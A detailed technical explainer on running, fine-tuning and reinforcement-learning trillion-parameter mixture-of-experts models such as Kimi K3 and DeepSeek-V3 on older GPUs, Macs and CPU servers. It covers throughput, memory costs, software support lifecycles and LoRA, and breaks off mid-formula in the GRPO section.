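Two Macs can run a trillion-parameter model. A user on the discussion page of Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2.7-Code* reports 20 tokens a second from two M3 Ultras, with the experts in their original 4-bit form. The setup handled one request at a time, and after every reboot the Thunderbolt link returned to a setting that corrupted data under load. If one Mac ran out of memory, both had to restart before the model would load again.

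### Why long inputs take so long

Prefill requires a lot of arithmetic, and these machines are slow at it. Kimi K3 needs about 208 billion operations per token. Willison puts the M3 Ultra at 26 TFLOPS, a twelfth of an A100's speed, so four M3 Ultras could process at most 500 tokens a second. Ziskind's cluster reached nearly half that rate.

A server's GPU can do the arithmetic, but most of the weights are in main memory. For long prompts, llama.cpp can copy the experts to the GPU one layer at a time and use them for a whole batch of tokens. K3's 4-bit experts take up about 1,450 GB. Two V100s, each with a 16 GB/s PCIe connection, would need about 45 seconds to load them all, so they would process about 90 tokens a second in batches of 4,096. The forum poster's estimate of 800 to 1,400 roughly matches the V100s' arithmetic speed but leaves out the copying time. Larger batches would help, but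 they take more GPU memory.

The next table shows how long each tested machine would take to read 100,000 tokens if it kept up its measured speed. Most would slow down as the text grew.

| Machine | Model | Output tokens/s | Input tokens/s | Time to read 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPYC, 768 GB DDR5, 16,000-token prompt | Kimi K2.5 | 2.4 | 6 | 4.5 hours |
| DDR4 server, Tesla T4 | Kimi K2.7 Code | 2.5 | 9 | 3.1 hours |
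| Two 2016 Xeons, two RTX 5090s | GLM-4.7 | 6.1 | 16 | 1.7 hours |
| 768 GB DDR5, two RTX 5090s | Kimi K3 | 4 | 50–70 | 24–33 minutes |
| EPYC, RTX PRO 6000 | Kimi K2.5 | 19.6 | 45–129 | 13–37 minutes |
| Four M3 Ultra Macs | Kimi K3 | 14.7 | 238 | 7 minutes |
| Two M3 Ultra Macs | Kimi K2.7 Code | 20 | 286 | 6 minutes |

The wait is about 28 minutes for K3 on the RTX 5090 machine at 60 tokens a second, the middle of its range, compared with an estimated 17 seconds for DeepSeek-V3 on eight A100s.

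### What slow reading does to agents

An agent reads far more than it writes, because every file it opens and every command it runs adds text to its context. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps, reading 2,000 new tokens and writing 500 at each one. If the software keeps the KV cache between steps, the machine reads 100,000 tokens in total, which takes 28 minutes at 60 tokens a second. Writing 25,000 tokens at 4 a second takes another 1.7 hours. Without the cache, the machine must reread the whole conversation at every step, about 3.2 million tokens in total, and the reading alone takes more than 14 hours.

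Real agents can reuse most of their context. Umans' *Kimi K3 from day zero* reports that 89.7% of the input came from the cache when the company replayed agent traffic on its own K3 servers. In the K2.5 test on the EPYC, a first prompt of about 16,000 tokens took 44 minutes to read, while a similar prompt with 356 new tokens took less than two minutes. But a small change near the start of a prompt, such as a new timestamp, can invalidate the cache after that point. The two-Mac set-up had no such cache.

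Users disagree about whether the Macs are fast enough. One wrote in the K2.7 Code discussion that an agent's input grows to between 60,000 and 80,000 tokens within seconds, and called the set-up "completely unusable". Another thought four minutes was a reasonable wait for a model of that quality. Delays that can be acceptable in an overnight job would make a live coding session pointless, because someone is waiting for each step.

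Pairing a Mac with a machine that does arithmetic faster could shorten the wait. Willison describes a test in which the company EXO ran prefill on Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer with 100 TFLOPS but only 273 GB/s of memory bandwidth. The Spark sent the KV cache over Ethernet to a Mac, which did the decoding. K3 can also run on a cluster of machines with the Spark's GB10 chip. In *Full Kimi K3 running on 16x GB10 cluster*, the owner of 16 such machines reported 15 tokens a second, and later wrote in the thread that K3 had "started to be usable" in a coding agent.

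### Prices after the memory shortage

Memory is now the main cost of a server like this. Memory prices rose sharply from late 2025 as AI data centres bought up much of the supply. Before hobbyists were paying the full increase, a participant in *Help w/ Faster prefill on CPU-MoE?* estimated that a 56-core Xeon with 512 GB of DDR5 and an RTX 3090 would cost about €5,000.

The poster who proposed the DDR4 server put its total cost at $6,230 to $9,150. Several replies called that impossible. The table shows the memory prices quoted in that mid-2026 thread and what 1.5 TB would cost at each. The quoted prices are users' recollections and asking prices, not a market survey.

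| Memory | Price per module | Cost of 1.5 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 64 GB DDR4, original estimate | $170–250 | $4,080–6,000 |
| 16 GB DDR4, bought in China | $90 | $8,640 |
| 128 GB DDR4 | $1,800 | $21,600 |
| 128 GB DDR5, second-hand | $2,000 | $24,000 |
| 32 GB DDR5 | $1,000 | $48,000 |

The lowest price from a buyer is for 16 GB modules, but 1.5 TB would take 96 modules, and the proposed server has at most 32 slots. A realistic DDR4 machine for K3 at 4 bits would therefore probably cost more than $20,000. At the DDR5 prices in the table, 512 GB would cost $8,000 to $16,000, more than the earlier estimate for the whole Xeon machine.

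The other parts are cheap. The buyer of the 16 GB modules paid $100 to $150 for each 38-core engineering-sample Xeon and about $400 for a used server without processors or memory. The whole machine, with 256 GB of memory, cost about $2,200. It ran a 2-bit DeepSeek-V4-Flash at about 15 tokens a second without a GPU. A smaller model suits a small budget much better than K3 does.

Macs have also become more expensive. In 2025, Geerling described an M3 Ultra as a $10,000 system in *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio*. Ziskind's Macs cost about $16,000 each, or $64,000 for four, according to MindStudio. Apple has since discontinued the 512 GB model, so buyers now depend on the second-hand market.

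Neither the Macs nor the old servers count as AI accelerators under US export rules, which set a threshold of 4,800 points by the Commerce Department's scoring method. The M3 Ultra scores about 416, a fifth of the V100's score, and DDR4-era server processors score even lower. Adding an RTX 5090, which scores about 6,700, can change that, but the Tesla T4 in the old DDR4 server scores only about 1,040.

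## When software stops supporting old GPUs

An old GPU can have enough memory for a model but still be unable to run it because the required software no longer supports the chip or never did. That software comes in layers, each with its own list of supported chips.

| Layer | What it does | Last version for the V100 |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Passes work from programs to the GPU | Series 580 |
| CUDA toolkit | Translates source code into machine code for the GPU | 12.9 |
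| PyTorch | Supplies the mathematical operations most AI software uses | 2.14 as a ready-made package |
| Serving engine, such as vLLM or SGLang | Loads the model, manages memory and schedules requests | vLLM 0.18, according to its forum |
| Kernels for a particular model | Carry out its attention and expert calculations | Varies by model |

The first three layers and the main serving engines still support the A100 and H100. The gaps for these chips are in the last row.

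### How the V100 lost support

Developers compile GPU code separately for each generation of chip, and a software package normally contains machine code only for the generations it supports. When a software layer drops support for a chip, new versions of that layer leave out the code for it, but copies people already have keep working.

Nvidia dropped the V100 and all older chips from version 13.0 of the CUDA toolkit, released in 2025. Nvidia's *Navigating GPU Architecture Support* advises developers who still write for these chips to stay on version 12.9. Programs built with that version will run on any chip the driver supports. Nvidia will maintain the 580 driver series until mid-2028, and a 2026 update to that series still lists the V100. After mid-2028, the driver will still work but will no longer get security fixes. It may also fail on later versions of Linux, so the owner might eventually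 have to stop upgrading the operating system too.

A change in one layer of software often forces a change in the next. PyTorch includes cuDNN, Nvidia's library of neural-network routines, and newer versions of cuDNN don't support the V100. According to PyTorch's *Dropping Volta support from CUDA-12.8 binaries for release 2.11*, keeping the V100 would have prevented PyTorch from updating cuDNN, so version 2.11 supported the chip only in a separate package built with the older CUDA 12.6. vLLM 0.20 then dropped the V100 altogether. In the thread *Support for V100 (sm 70) on vllm 0.20*, a user reported trying and failing to install that version with CUDA 12.6, and the forum's bot recommended vLLM 0.18 or earlier, or a newer GPU.

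PyTorch is now dropping the CUDA 12.6 package as well. Its *Notice* (2026) announced that version 2.14 would be the last to include one. V100 owners can still compile later versions themselves, using the commands in the notice. PyTorch will also keep one CUDA 12.6 build under automatic testing, but only to check that the code compiles, so an error that appears only when the code runs on a V100 could go unnoticed.

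The V100 lost toolkit support eight years after its launch and will lose driver support after eleven. If Nvidia kept the same schedule for later chips, the A100 would lose toolkit support in about 2028 and driver support in about 2031, and the H100 would lose them in about 2030 and 2033. These dates are extrapolated from the V100, not announced by Nvidia.

Volunteers have replaced some of the software support that V100 owners lost. 1CatAI's *1Cat-vLLM* is a version of vLLM that serves recent models in Alibaba's Qwen family on the V100, using its own attention and 4-bit kernels. *datacentre under the desk* (2026) describes a V100 that cost 720 Australian dollars with cooling and runs two models, of 26 and 35 billion parameters, at about 55 to 100 tokens a second. Its author published ready-made programs so others could do the same. But the larger of these models is about a twentieth the size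 of DeepSeek-V3.

### Why new models fail on supported chips

In September 2025, DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp, which uses sparse attention, in which each new token attends only to a selection of the earlier ones. vLLM (2025) supported the model on the day of release, using kernels from DeepSeek's FlashMLA and DeepGEMM libraries. But vLLM's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* guide lists only Hopper and Blackwell data-centre GPUs, such as the H100 and B200, as supported "for now".

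vLLM's *Attention Backend Feature Support* explains that, at startup, vLLM picks the first attention kernel on a ranked list that suits both the chip and the model. If none does, it stops and prints the reasons. In *The model startup using vllm failed*, beausoft posted one of these error messages after trying to run a 4-bit version of V3.2 on eight A100s. vLLM had rejected FlashMLA's sparse kernel because it didn't support the chip, and a kernel written in the programming language Triton only because it didn't support sparse attention. The publisher of the 4-bit model got the same error on its own A100s and advised waiting for vLLM to add support.

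Age only partly explains the error, because owners of the RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card newer than the H100, reported it too. The H100 has special instructions for multiplying large blocks of numbers in the background, and the B200 has a different set for the same purpose. Developers write their fastest kernels around these instructions, which neither the A100 nor the RTX PRO 6000 can execute. Recompiling the code is therefore not enough, and someone has to write a different kernel for those cards.

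A kernel written in Triton is easier to move between chips. vLLM has a general attention kernel that uses the same source code on Nvidia, AMD and Intel GPUs. SGLang's *Attention Backend* page lists a Triton kernel for DeepSeek's sparse attention, but only for prefill, so decode needs a different kernel. Portable kernels are usually slower than ones written for a single chip.

H100 owners are starting to miss some features too. vLLM's *GLM-5.3-Flash* guide says that GPUs of the H100's generation must store this model's KV cache at 16 bits, while Blackwell GPUs can use 8. A decode mode that cuts the time per token for one user from 5.15 to 2.93 milliseconds runs only on GB300s. New versions can also break a working set-up. vLLM's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash* guide cites a user whose eight H100s ran the July release of the model with vLLM 0.26.0 but failed at startup with 0.27.0. The owner can stay on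 the older version until the developers fix such a fault.

Software support for new models can lag even on AMD's newest chips. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro came out, SemiAnalysis could not use the model's original FP4 and FP8 weights on the MI355X, then AMD's current chip, so it tested a version with all weights in FP8. Older AMD chips may get no support at all. vLLM's developers have verified V4-Flash on the MI300X, from 2023, but the AMD version of GLM-5.3-Flash supports only the MI350X and MI355X.

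### How long ports take

vLLM added support for DeepSeek's V4 models on their release day, but not on the A100 generation. The thread *Has anyone successfully deploy deepseek-v4-flash on 8xL40s?* mentions failures on the A800, caused mainly by DeepGEMM's lack of kernels for that chip.

yobo2u filled the gap with the conversion that gave a single user about 217 tokens a second on eight A800s. According to FriendliAI's copy of the account, it works only with SGLang 0.5.16 and a monkeypatch, which is code that replaces parts of a program while it runs. Other engines, and SGLang without the patch, can't load the converted weights.

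The table compares this port with three other cases. The release date for GLM-5.2 comes from Nvidia, and the one for the July weights comes from vLLM's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash* page for Huawei chips.

| Model | Release date | Chips | Working software |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | September 29, 2025 | H100 and B200 generations | Same day |
| DeepSeek-V4 | April 24, 2026 | H200, B200 and newer | Same day |
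| GLM-5.2 | June 16, 2026 | GB10 desktop machines | Within a week |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, July weights | July 31, 2026 | A100 and A800 | By September 1, 2026 |

The A100 port therefore appeared within a month of the release of those weights, and within about four months of the model's first release in April. Only a developer who understands GPU software could have written it, but using it is much easier. yobo2u put the weights on two public sites and the patch on GitHub, so anyone with eight A100s can download both.

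A port can also remain useful when a developer improves a model without changing its design. According to vLLM's guide, V4-Flash's July weights scored 82.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 61.8 for the April preview. On DeepSWE, a software-engineering test, the score rose from 7.3 to 54.4. The July files have the same basic design but include a draft module that needs newer software. A port written for the April preview would have needed some work to support that module, but not new attention kernels. GLM-5.2 uses the same kind of sparse attention as DeepSeek-V3.2, so part of a port for one could be reused for the other.

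Older chips get better support when a company has a reason to provide it. Huawei's Ascend 910B, which has 64 GB of memory, runs an INT8 version of V4-Flash's July weights. vLLM's guide describes a test on eight of these chips, using a version of vLLM made for Huawei's hardware, in which the KV cache had room for 887,046 tokens. The A100 has INT8 circuits and more memory than the 910B, so the lack of an official version for it is probably due more to priorities than to the chip's limits.

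### Kernels written with AI

Coding agents are making ports easier. In *GLM-5.2 on a 4× GB10 cluster*, the owner of four of Nvidia's small desktop machines got the model running at about 20 to 22 tokens a second, with 15% of its routed experts removed to save memory. The owner wrote that getting sparse attention and speculative decoding to work was a hassle, but that "Claude did 90% of the work".

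In 2026, a solo developer called Haru-neo wrote a complete inference engine for the V100, with what the developer calls heavy AI assistance on the GPU code. Haru-neo recommends vLLM or SGLang for A100s and H100s because both are faster and better tested on those chips.

Contributors to the main engines also use AI. In May 2026, zyongye (2026) submitted a change to the code that runs DeepSeek-V4's sparse attention in vLLM. In the submission, zyongye disclosed developing the change with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and reviewing every changed line, as the project's rules require.

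None of these developers measured how long the work would have taken without AI, so the time saved is uncertain. But the GB10 and V100 projects show that one person can now do work that used to need a specialist team. That person may not need a closed model either, since V4-Flash already runs on A800s and could help write the next port.

Checking the result still takes effort because a faulty kernel may return slightly wrong numbers instead of crashing, and the model then makes more mistakes without any error message. The patched system was stable over yobo2u's 900 requests, but yobo2u didn't test whether its answers were as good as the original model's.

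For A100 owners, missing software mostly means waiting weeks or months after a new model design appears, and losing some speed. V100 owners are more limited because they must also maintain their own versions of the general software layers. On either chip, a model that already works will keep working with its existing software.

### Withdrawing support on purpose

Nvidia describes the V100's removal from the toolkit as part of its normal support process, and PyTorch gave a technical reason for its decision. But a government that wanted to limit the use of old chips could ask Nvidia to end support for the A100 and H100 early, or to build a location check into new drivers.

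Nvidia controls the driver, the CUDA toolkit and cuDNN, but not PyTorch, vLLM or SGLang. Those are open source, so others can restore code that the main projects remove. If Nvidia ended support for the A100, owners could keep their current driver and keep compiling new kernels with their current toolkit. They would have trouble only when a new model needed software incompatible with those versions.

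Owners could avoid a location check in new drivers by not installing them, just as they can with Fleet Intelligence. New engines often need a recent driver, so they may not run on an old one. However, Nvidia offers libraries that let newer CUDA software run on older drivers for some data-centre GPUs. In *Is there a way to perform DeepSeek-V4-Flash inference using vLLM*, the forum's bot suggests these libraries to the owner of eight H800s, but warns that they may not work for every model. Nvidia could stop releasing them, but it couldn't recall the copies people already have.

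Ending support early would hurt lawful owners most. A university or cloud company whose machines serve many users needs security fixes, so it would have to replace working GPUs or accept a growing risk of attack. Someone who runs smuggled chips on a closed network can tolerate an unpatched driver for years. Ending support early would also lower the resale price of old GPUs, which would benefit buyers who don't care about official support.

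Nvidia could spare lawful owners some of this by continuing security fixes after it stops adding features. It already does so for GeForce gaming cards from the V100's generation and the two before it, which will get quarterly security updates through October 2028. But owners of smuggled chips could install such fixes too.

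## Fine-tuning a 600-billion-parameter model on an older cluster

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on far less text than its developer used. In supervised fine-tuning, the owner supplies prompts with the answers the model should give. For each batch of examples, the software runs the model forward and measures the error in its predictions. It then works backwards through the layers to calculate a gradient for every weight, which shows how a small change in that weight would affect the error. An optimizer uses the gradients to adjust the weights.

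One server with eight A100s can run DeepSeek-V3 at 4 bits. Updating all of the model's weights in the usual way takes at least 17 such servers, mainly because of memory.

### Memory for full-parameter training

Adam, the most common optimizer, keeps two running averages for each weight and uses them to set the size of each update. Storing these averages along with the weights and gradients takes 16 bytes per parameter.

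| Stored item | Bytes per parameter |
|---|---|
| Weight in BF16 | 2 |
| Gradient in BF16 | 2 |
| 32-bit copy of the weight | 4 |
| Average gradient | 4 |
| Average squared gradient | 4 |

The 32-bit copy of the weights preserves updates that would be lost to rounding in BF16. Near 0.02, neighbouring BF16 values are about 0.00012 apart. Adam typically changes a weight by roughly the learning rate, which starts at 0.00005 in the settings that *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives for fine-tuning V3. If an update of that size were added directly to a BF16 weight of 0.02, the result would round back to the original value.

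DeepSeek-V3 therefore needs 671 billion × 16 bytes, or 10.7 TB, which would fill 135 A100s with 80 GB each. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, needs 44.8 TB, or 560 A100s. The cluster must store gradients and optimizer data for every expert, including those a given token doesn't use, so mixture of experts doesn't reduce this memory. These totals leave out activations, which the backward pass needs.

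### Time for full-parameter training

Each token takes about two operations per active parameter in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Half of the backward work carries the error to earlier layers, and the other half calculates the weight gradients.

training operations = 6 × active parameters × tokens

Fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, on one billion tokens takes 2.2 × 10^20 operations. An A100 running at 40% of its 312 TFLOPS would need about 490 hours, so 256 of them would need about two hours.

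Large MoE models seldom reach 40% of a chip's peak 16-bit speed in training. DeepSeek reported that pre-training V3 took 180,000 H800-hours per trillion tokens, which works out to 35%, even though much of the arithmetic was in FP8. Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports 320 TFLOPS per H100 for Qwen3-235B in BF16, or 32%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% on B300s, a newer version of the B200, or 18% including the slow periods after restarts. PyTorch's starting rate for DeepSeek-V3 on 256 B200s was 651 tokens a second per GPU, or only 6%.

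| Measured on | Share of 16-bit speed | A100-hours per billion tokens at that share |
|---|---|---|
| Usual assumption | 40% | 490 |
| DeepSeek-V3, H800s | 35% | 570 |
| Qwen3-235B, H100s | 32% | 610 |
| Beam, B300s | 21% | 940 |
| DeepSeek-V3, B200s before tuning | 6% | 3,100 |

Nobody appears to have published a comparable utilization figure for a large MoE model on A100s. Their slower arithmetic makes high utilization easier to reach, but fine-tuning uses smaller and more uneven batches than pre-training, which lowers it. At 20% utilization, a cautious figure for planning, one billion tokens would take about 1,000 A100-hours.

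### Saving memory at the cost of time

Changing the optimizer reduces the number of chips needed to hold the training data.

| Optimizer | Bytes per parameter | 80 GB chips for DeepSeek-V3 | 80 GB chips for Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 16 | 135 | 560 |
| Muon | 12 | 101 | 420 |
| Adam with 8-bit averages | 10 | 84 | 350 |

Muon, which Moonshot and DeepSeek use for most weights in their recent models, keeps only the average gradient. DeepSeek replaced Adam with a method similar to Muon for one new component of V4.1-Flash, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* gives the memory Adam would have needed as the reason. Moonshot's technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) recommends Muon for fine-tuning K2, because a model trained with Muon gives the best results when it is also fine-tuned with Muon.

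Muon saves memory but needs more arithmetic. At every step, it runs each weight matrix's update through a series of matrix multiplications to keep a few directions from dominating the change. *Dion3* (Amsel, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this takes 2% of the time when pre-training Kimi K2 with batches of 67 million tokens, and 17% when fine-tuning a dense 70-billion-parameter model on 32 H100s with batches of 131,072 tokens.

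Muon's share of the arithmetic could be much larger for an MoE model, because Muon's work depends on total parameters, while the rest depends on active parameters and batch size. Muon needs about 3.1 × 10^16 operations per step for DeepSeek-V3's experts, according to Amsel and colleagues' formula. With 131,072 tokens per batch, the forward and backward passes need about 2.9 × 10^16, so Muon would roughly double the arithmetic. It would add only 3% with the largest batch that DeepSeek's fine-tuning settings allow, which is 128 examples of 32,768 tokens, or 4.2 million tokens.

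Dion3, a revised version of Muon, cuts the optimizer's running time by up to a factor of six. Part of the gain comes from kernels written for the H100 and B200 generations, but the other main saving comes from processing only some rows of each matrix at each step, which should work on A100s too.

Storing Adam's averages in 8 bits adds little training time because the software expands each average only when it updates the corresponding weight. Rounding the averages could make training less stable, so an owner would need to test this method on the model being fine-tuned.

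Sharding divides the stored data among the GPUs so that no two hold the same part. In ZeRO-3, its fullest form, the GPUs collect each layer's weights just before using them and discard them afterwards. For DeepSeek-V3, every server must receive 1,342 GB of BF16 weights twice per step and exchange gradients of the same size, about 4 TB in total. This takes at least 20 seconds over eight 200-gigabit network links. The arithmetic for a batch of 4.2 million tokens would take 256 A100s about 29 seconds at 40% utilization. With small batches, the transfers would take longer than the arithmetic.

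Offloading keeps the training state in the servers' ordinary memory and sends parts of it to the GPUs as needed. *MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun et al., 2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model on a single H200 in a server with 1.5 TB of memory. Its software fetches the next layer while the GPU computes the current one, and the CPU runs the Adam optimizer, so Adam's running averages never cross the slow connection to the GPU. On a card with the A100's arithmetic speed, it trained a 7-billion-parameter model at 128 TFLOPS, compared with 36 for an older offloading method.

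Six servers with 2 TB of ordinary memory each could hold the 10.7 TB of training state for DeepSeek-V3. Adam reads and writes about 28 bytes per parameter at each step, which would take about 16 seconds if each server had 200 GB/s of memory bandwidth. The servers' 48 A100s would take about 155 seconds to do the arithmetic for a 4.2-million-token batch, so running Adam on the CPUs would add about 10% to that time. Network traffic would add more, and nobody appears to have tested fine-tuning on a cluster this small.

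### What an older cluster lacks

A100s can't train in FP8, but this slows training less than one would expect from the chips' data sheets. In PyTorch's test on B200s, faster communication between experts raised training speed by 32%, to 859 tokens a second. Adding 8-bit arithmetic for the experts raised it by only another 7%, to 918. Moonshot trained all of Kimi K2 on H800s without FP8 arithmetic because it had seen signs in early tests that FP8 might reduce quality. It used FP8 only to store some activations.

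Slow links between servers are a bigger problem. Training software usually puts different experts on different GPUs and sends each token's data to the experts it needs. In DeepSeek-V3, a token goes to 8 experts in each of 58 layers. Each expert receives and returns 7,168 16-bit numbers in both the forward and backward passes, which adds up to about 27 MB per token. With 4.2 million tokens spread over 256 GPUs, each GPU would send about 436 GB per step if every expert were on another server.

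A 200-gigabit link for each GPU, as in Nvidia's A100 servers, would carry this traffic in 17 seconds, and good software can do much of the transfer during the 29 seconds of arithmetic. If eight GPUs shared one 100-gigabit Ethernet connection, the transfer would take more than four and a half minutes. According to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*, even clusters with fast links can spend up to 60% of training time on this traffic without optimization.

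Long examples also need a lot of memory. The software can save only each layer's input and recalculate the rest during the backward pass, which adds about a third to the arithmetic. For DeepSeek-V3, those inputs still take 61 × 7,168 × 2 bytes, or 874 KB per token. An example of 32,768 tokens therefore takes 29 GB, and the model's scores for every possible next token take another 17 GB in 32-bit numbers. Several GPUs can split the text of one example between them. Moonshot also moved activations from GPU memory to ordinary memory.

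On V100s, the narrow range of FP16 affects gradients as well as activations. Small gradients can round to zero, so the software has to rescale them throughout training.

### Converting a model released in FP8 or FP4

DeepSeek supplies a script that converts V3's FP8 weights to BF16, and HPC-AI's *Shocking Release! DeepSeek 671B Fine-Tuning Guide Revealed* tells users to run it before training. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Customize DeepSeek-R1 671b model using Amazon SageMaker HyperPod recipes*, a copy of an Amazon guide, also converts the weights to BF16 and disables FP8.

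Converting FP4 weights to BF16 is just as easy. Shrinking the model back to FP4 after training is harder, because neighbouring FP4 values are far apart and rounding the new weights to them can erase many of the changes that fine-tuning made.

Quantization-aware training avoids this. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, running the rounded weights in FP8 let DeepSeek reuse its existing training system. On A100s, the software could run them in BF16 instead. This would take as much memory as ordinary full-parameter training, because the optimizer still keeps its 32-bit copy of the weights.

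### How LoRA works

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) avoids most of the memory cost by freezing the original weights. Next to a weight matrix W, the software adds two thin matrices, A and B, and changes the layer's output to:

output = Wx + (α / r) × B(Ax)

Here x is the layer's input. Matrix A reduces it to r numbers, where r is called the rank, and B expands them to the size of the output. The constant α scales the change. At the start, A contains random numbers and B contains only zeros, so the model behaves exactly as before. Training then adjusts A and B while W stays fixed. Afterwards, the owner can add (α / r) × BA to W or keep the small matrices, called an adapter, in a separate file.

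One expert matrix in DeepSeek-V3 has 7,168 × 2,048, or 14.7 million, parameters. A rank-8 adapter for it has 8 × (7,168 + 2,048), or about 74,000, parameters, 0.5% as many. Adapters for all the experts would have about 3.3 billion parameters and take 53 GB of memory to train with Adam. Adapters for the attention layers alone would take less than 1 GB.

LoRA also doesn't calculate gradients for the frozen weights, so it takes about four operations per active parameter per token instead of six. It still has to propagate the error back through every layer, which is why it reduces memory use far more than training time.

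QLoRA keeps the original weights in 4 bits, which is possible because they don't change during fine-tuning. The GPU expands them as it uses them, as it does when running the model. DeepSeek-V3 should then fit on one server with eight 80 GB A100s.

| Item | Memory |
|---|---|
| 4-bit weights with scales | 349 GB |
| Rank-8 adapters on all experts, with Adam | 53 GB |
| Layer inputs for one 32,768-token example | 29 GB |
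| Next-token scores for that example | 17 GB |
| Left for temporary data, out of 640 GB | 192 GB |

At 20% utilization, the server would process about 3,400 tokens a second, so 10 million tokens (20,000 examples of 500 tokens each) would take about 50 minutes. Nobody appears to have published a timed run of this kind on A100s. Repeatedly expanding the weights could make the job several times slower, but it would still finish in an afternoon.

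### When LoRA is enough

LoRA works about as well as full-parameter training when the new data is limited and the task is narrow. *LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman et al., Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) found no gap between the two on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets. LoRA fell behind when the dataset was too large for the adapter to absorb. It also did worse with adapters only on the attention layers than with adapters on the layers that hold most of the weights, including the experts.

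Fireworks' *Make Kimi K3 Yours* makes a similar distinction. The company sells LoRA training for Kimi K3 and recommends it for style, output formats and tool use. It still considers full-parameter training useful for teaching many unrelated tasks at once, or a new language or field. Fireworks also sells full-parameter training, so it has less reason to exaggerate what LoRA can do.

Most direct comparisons of LoRA-type methods with full fine-tuning use much smaller models. *PEFT-Arena* (2026) tests models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. In supervised training, it used a learning rate four times as high for the LoRA-type methods as for full fine-tuning, so an owner who reused the settings from a full run might wrongly conclude that LoRA doesn't work. Nobody appears to have published a side-by-side test at 671 billion parameters. A larger model may need a smaller change to learn a task because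 it already contains more knowledge, but this is a guess.

The best evidence at this size shows only that LoRA improves on the original model. KVCache-AI's *KTransformers Fine-Tuning × LLaMA-Factory Integration* reports that a rank-8 adapter raised DeepSeek-V3's score on multiple-choice questions about African medicine from 58% to 79%. Its developers used at most 20,000 examples and describe the results as proof that the system works, not as general conclusions about LoRA. They put adapters only on the attention layers, so adapters on the experts might have raised the score further.

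### Published runs above 600 billion parameters

The most detailed public account of a full-parameter run is ScienceOne-AI's *DeepSeek-V3/R1-617B Full Parameter Fine-Tuning Guide* (2025), by the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the company Beijing Wenge. It describes a cluster of 32 servers, each with eight H100s and 2 TB of system memory. The guide doesn't say where the cluster was or how the team got access to H100s despite the US export restrictions.

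The team trained on about 100,000 examples with a context length of 32,000 tokens. With ZeRO-3 and offloading, training worked on both 16 and 32 servers. Without offloading, even 32 servers ran out of memory. By the 16-byte count, each of the 256 GPUs would have held 42 GB of weights, gradients and optimizer states, so activations and temporary data must have needed more than the remaining 38 GB of its 80 GB memory. The recommended setup used about 74 GB per GPU, so it should also fit on 80 GB A100s. Each checkpoint took 7.4 TB of disk space, and the team recommends having at least 100 TB.

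The guide gives no running time. If every example had the full 32,768 tokens, one pass would cover 3.3 billion tokens and take about 1,000 H100-hours at 20% utilization, or four hours on 256 GPUs. At $2 per GPU-hour, Hyperstack's spot rate for H100s, the pass would cost about $2,000. Offloading and weight traffic could easily make it several times more expensive.

The next table compares this run with three others. The costs for ScienceOne-AI and HPC-AI assume $2 per GPU-hour.

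| Run on a 671B DeepSeek model | Method | Chips | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Supervised and reinforcement learning | 512 H800s | 80 hours | $82,000 |
| ScienceOne-AI | Full-parameter, supervised | 256 H100s | 4 hours or more (estimate) | $2,000 or more (estimate) |
| HPC-AI | LoRA on BF16 weights | 24 H100s | not published | $48 an hour |
| KVCache-AI | LoRA, experts on the CPU | Two 48 GB RTX 4090s | 69 hours per 10 million tokens | owner's hardware |

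DeepSeek calculated its own figure for turning V3 into R1, also at $2 per GPU-hour. It leaves out failed experiments and the earlier model that supplied some of the training examples.

HPC-AI needed 24 H100s because it kept the frozen weights in BF16, where they take up 1,342 GB of the chips' 1,920 GB of memory. Its sample command limits each training example to 256 tokens, which is too short for long reasoning.

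KVCache-AI needed much less GPU memory, about 70 GB, because its software kept attention on the two gaming cards and ran the experts on an Intel server processor with 1.2 to 1.3 TB of ordinary memory. A step of 8,192 tokens took 203 seconds, or about 40 tokens a second. At that speed, a weekend is enough to change a model's style or teach it a narrow subject, but training on one billion tokens would take more than nine months. The memory alone would cost about $20,000 at mid-2026 prices for second-hand DDR5.

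An owner can also pay a company to run the whole fine-tuning job. Fireworks charges about $65 for a small reinforcement-learning run that trains a Kimi K3 adapter on 860,000 tokens, and says it finishes in 30 to 60 minutes. By the LoRA formula, a single H100 at 20% utilization could do the training arithmetic in about half an hour, which would cost $1 at the spot rate. Most of the price must therefore cover generating the answers, keeping the 2.8-trillion-parameter model loaded, and the company's margin.

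## Reinforcement learning on older clusters

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers rather than on the correct answers an owner must supply for supervised fine-tuning. A grader scores the model's answers, and training makes the better ones more likely. Developers use it to teach models to reason at length and to work as agents. It requires a training cluster like those described above, plus enough computing power to run the model thousands of times per step.

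### One training step

A training step begins with a batch of prompts, such as mathematics problems with known answers. An inference engine uses the current model to generate several rollouts for each prompt. A grader then gives each rollout a reward. For mathematics, DeepSeek gave 1 if the final answer matched the reference answer and 0 if it didn't, with a separate reward for following the required format.

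DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model answers a question four times and only the first answer is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The model learns from a question only if it gets some answers right and some wrong, because every advantage is zero when all four answers are right or all four are wrong.

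The training software then adjusts the weights to maximize the average of this expression over the rollouts, as *DeepSeek-R1* sets out:

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × D

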